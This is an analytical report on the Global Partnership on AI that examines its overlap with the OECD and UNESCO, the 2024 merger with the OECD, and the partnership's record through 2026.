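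Canada paid for much of the group's work. *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), from the federal innovation department (ISED), covers research posts, AI institutes, business clusters and computing power, but does not include GPAI or CEIMIA among the programmes it lists. In its survey of researchers who held posts funded by the strategy, 42 per cent said their research would not have happened without the money. An evaluation of GPAI would need a similar question, but nobody seems to have asked officials in its member governments what they would have done without the experts' reports.

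## Overlap with the OECD and UNESCO

Without the experts' reports, officials could have turned to other international bodies for advice on AI. The OECD had worked on AI policy since 2016, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, issued ethical standards for AI in 2021. Whether GPAI was redundant depends on how much its work overlapped with theirs.

Governments may give two bodies the same mandate, such as writing principles for AI. The bodies may instead have different mandates but cover the same subjects, as when one compares data protection laws and the other builds software for sharing data safely. They may also share people or answer to the same governments.

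A shared mandate is the most wasteful kind of overlap, because governments pay for two staffs and can quote whichever body suits them. A shared subject wastes effort only if both bodies do the same work. A second study can catch mistakes in the first, and a prototype can test whether a principle works in practice. Shared experts often help because they can tell each group what the other is planning, but this takes up their time, and GPAI's experts were volunteers.

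### The OECD as host and competitor

Formally, the OECD set principles and GPAI was to apply them, but GPAI's experts also advised on regulation, which made the two mandates harder to distinguish.

Of the 28 countries in GPAI, 22 also belonged to the OECD. In the June 2024 concept note that set out the merger, GPAI listed five governments on its Steering Committee. Three of them (Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) also helped to lead the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. These governments could see both programmes and were well placed to object to duplicated work.

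The note also listed the working groups on each side. Matched by subject, they line up roughly like this:

| GPAI's Experts Group | Closest groups in ONE AI |
|---|---|
| Data governance | AI data and privacy |
| Responsible AI | AI risk and accountability; compute and climate |
| Future of work | None |
| Innovation and commercialisation | None |
| None | AI index; AI futures; AI incidents |

The data groups of GPAI and ONE AI look most alike. The climate project of GPAI's responsible AI group was also similar to ONE AI's work on compute and climate. ONE AI had no group on jobs, although the OECD studied AI and work in a separate programme.

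However, similar titles are poor evidence of duplicated work. In the note, GPAI gave no example of a duplicated project and left the secretariat to "identify gaps and duplication" after the merger.

Andrew Wyckoff, the former OECD director, argued in his Brookings article that while GPAI produced little, the OECD "filled the vacuum" with help from ONE AI. The OECD produced a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, which became the basis for risk management frameworks. It also began defining and tracking AI incidents and assembling tools to address problems such as biased training data. In his view, this record attracted experts who wanted their work to have an impact.

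Some of these products had clear effects. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's revised 2023 definition. But the OECD already had a definition in its 2019 principles, before GPAI existed, and it consulted the public on the classification scheme in 2021, when GPAI was about a year old. Defining AI is also close to setting norms, which, according to Wyckoff himself, governments wanted to keep away from GPAI. His charge is stronger for the incident tracking and the tools, because governments did want that kind of practical help from GPAI. Even there, he was describing work that GPAI had failed to do rather than work it had duplicated.

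GPAI and the OECD worked together in at least one area, producing a joint study on the footprint of AI computing instead of two separate ones. It is less clear how typical this was. When OECD (2024) announced the merger, it said that the step followed "close co-operation". A year later, *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), an OECD blog post about a GPAI workshop, described the two as having been "working separately" and "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated". Both accounts come from insiders promoting the merged body, with the first making the merger look like a natural next step and the second making it look like a clear improvement.

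### UNESCO's principles and tools

UNESCO's mandate was closer to the OECD's than to GPAI's. In November 2021 all 193 of its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding guide to developing their own laws. Governments now had two sets of international principles, from the OECD and UNESCO, and the Experts Group had written neither. The United States had hoped to isolate China through GPAI. UNESCO's members include China, so for Washington, at least, it was no substitute for GPAI.

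The work overlapped most in tools for applying the principles. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is a set of questions that helps public bodies look for possible harms from an AI system, including before they buy it. In their 2022 report, the GPAI experts suggested working with UNESCO on similar tools. That would have been sensible, since two competing questionnaires about the same risks would mostly create extra work for the officials filling them in.

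UNESCO also had trouble getting governments to act. Roberts, Hine and colleagues reported in *Global AI governance* (2024) that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted the Recommendation had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. The figure comes from a UNESCO statement of March 2023, only 16 months after the adoption. Still, governments had negotiated and approved the Recommendation themselves, unlike the Experts Group's reports, and most had not yet worked with UNESCO to apply it.

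Critics have said only in general terms that GPAI duplicated UNESCO's work. Wyckoff named UNESCO as one of several bodies in a crowded field but did not accuse GPAI of duplication. Roberts and colleagues wrote that separate efforts to develop AI principles had led to "detrimental fragmentation", but this applies better to the OECD and UNESCO than to a group that wrote no principles. Neither article identifies a GPAI project that repeated a UNESCO one.

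Governments disagreed about how much recognition to give UNESCO. At their New Delhi meeting in July 2024, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations (GPAI, 2024). In Belgrade that December, some members resisted a suggestion to mention UNESCO's recommendation again. The chair said members were "not fully aligned" on it, although she stressed the importance of working with UNESCO, which had sent a representative (GPAI, 2025). The declaration published after the meeting cites only the OECD's recommendation (GPAI, 2024). GPAI did not name the objectors. Sixteen more countries had joined through the merger, so the governments that had endorsed UNESCO's recommendation in July may not have changed their minds.

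### How the merger came about

The merger began with an expiring memorandum of understanding with Canada and France, under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat until December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new memorandum that year but failed, and GPAI did not explain why in the concept note. They then extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. In a December 2023 declaration, ministers were still promising to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

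A working group, initially of 18 Members, met five times between January and May 2024 to discuss GPAI's future. In March it offered the Members' representatives two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The representatives chose the joint body. They approved the final plan in June and then gave ministers two days to comment, treating silence as approval. The hosting arrangement was due to expire two days after that.

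The Indian news outlet Firstpost presented the same events as an expansion of GPAI. It reported that India's IT ministry, which chaired GPAI that year, had spent six months negotiating to include OECD countries and give the Global South a larger role in AI regulation.

One stated aim of the merger was "reducing costs and duplication". The duplication GPAI described most clearly was administrative, as it wanted to avoid two overlapping secretariats. Members had each been contributing EUR 54,000 to GPAI's secretariat. After the merger, OECD countries would pay for most of the work through the core budget they already funded. Members outside that budget, such as Senegal, would pay EUR 20,000 a year, a reduction of 63 per cent. The lower fee does not measure the merger's overall savings, because the OECD's budget took over costs that GPAI's members had been covering.

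Some of this history counts against the Experts Group. Members could not agree to renew the old arrangement, and the experts lost their votes under the new one. Wyckoff also thought the merger would fix GPAI's confusion over its mission. If governments had used the reports heavily, they might have found it easier to agree on how to continue the group.

But the end of the hosting agreement would have forced a decision even if the reports had been excellent. Governments kept GPAI's name and support centres and brought its experts into the new community. If they had thought the work worthless, they could have let GPAI close and saved the whole contribution. The merger is good evidence that Members wanted simpler administration and steadier funding, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the reports, which GPAI did not assess in the concept note.

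### Whether overlapping bodies do harm

The case for merging GPAI with the OECD's work is stronger if overlap weakens AI governance, but scholars disagree about whether it does. Roberts and colleagues describe the existing bodies as a weak "regime complex", meaning a set of institutions with few links between them and no one in overall charge. They argue that when several institutions do the same work, none has much authority. They give the example of technical standards, where four organisations are active and companies can choose the rules they prefer. They also warn that civil society groups with little money may be unable to take part in every forum.

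Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, see the same variety as a strength. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails, and argue that governments can likewise make progress in one forum while another is stuck. Some efforts will duplicate others, but these serve as "natural experiments" that show which approaches work. Wyckoff is one of the four authors, so the article is not independent support for his earlier views. It is also slightly inconsistent with those views, since the case for redundancy would have been a reason to keep GPAI separate.

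The two papers still have much in common. Roberts and colleagues also oppose a single authority for AI, partly because its mandate could not keep up with the technology. They would rather connect existing institutions than create new ones, and they suggest the OECD as a stopgap source of expert guidance. They add that some states might ignore that guidance because they see the OECD as mostly European. GPAI's merger with the OECD slightly weakens this objection, because it brought six non-OECD countries into the OECD's AI work on an equal footing.

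They differ on how much duplication costs. The comparison with the internet is weak on this point, because sending data by a second route adds almost no expense, while a second expert group requires money and the time of busy people. Natural experiments are also of little use unless someone compares the results, and no known study compares the effects of the Experts Group and ONE AI.

Roberts and colleagues also criticised GPAI directly, writing that its members had made "little progress" in agreeing on meaningful governance initiatives. The criticism is fair to the organisation, which produced no common rules. But governments had told GPAI in 2022 to leave norms and policy to others, so the experts' work should not be judged by the lack of such rules.

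### The record since July 2024

The integrated partnership held its first Plenary in November 2024, and its ministers met in Belgrade the following month. They may not have met again in 2025. Slovakia planned to host a GPAI summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025, where ministers would adopt a new declaration, according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). The city hosted an AI forum that week, but Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, did not mention a GPAI meeting among the three key events it described there. The list in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* ends with Belgrade.

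Ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, and the co-chairs, Singapore and Korea, issued a summary. According to GPAI (2026), ministers and heads of delegation praised the partnership's "growing relevance and influence" and the success of the merger. They were judging their own organisation. Their remark about "important bridges" between research and policy repeated a phrase the OECD had used when it announced the merger in July 2024, before the new body had held a Plenary.

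They also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. Their joining is slightly better evidence that governments value the partnership, because new members have to pay the annual fee and adhere to the OECD's recommendation. It does not show that governments use the experts' advice.

Many of the ministers' priority projects build on existing OECD products. These projects include tracking national AI policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, and expanding a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Ministers also wanted more companies to report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Other priorities were agriculture, a policy toolkit for member and non-member countries, and analysis of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision.

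Some of this work has appeared. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with organisations in several regions about how they use and govern agents. The OECD's later *Governing agentic AI* presents early findings on the same subject from the Hiroshima reports. The policy toolkit is also online. Most of these outputs are too recent for much uptake.

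The expert community now has over 500 members, according to the OECD, more than three times as many as the old Experts Group. The OECD's website has pages for GPAI's four original working groups alongside those for ONE AI's subjects, though the groups may not all still meet.

The support centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo still develop practical projects, many under the label "GPAI Associated". They also hold an annual innovation workshop. The May 2025 workshop in Tokyo drew over 170 people, who proposed pilot projects on multilingual datasets and further work on the policy toolkit. The 2026 workshop, held in Brazil at the invitation of the country's science ministry, had 75 participants from over fifteen countries.

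CEIMIA wrote in *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) that the topics in Brazil reflected Canadian priorities and that it would align its future work with Canada's next AI strategy. This could revive Wyckoff's complaint that Members felt little ownership of projects run from Montréal and Paris, although Brazil's invitation suggests that at least one other government was interested. The merger also left some risk of duplication inside the partnership. For example, the OECD secretariat and the centres' workshops have both taken up the policy toolkit, and this saves effort only if they work on it together.

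Kerry and colleagues, writing from outside the partnership, credited research and discussion in groups like the OECD and GPAI with helping governments in the G7 and elsewhere reach consensus faster. They did not separate GPAI's contribution from the OECD's, and they published the article in February 2025, seven months after the merger.
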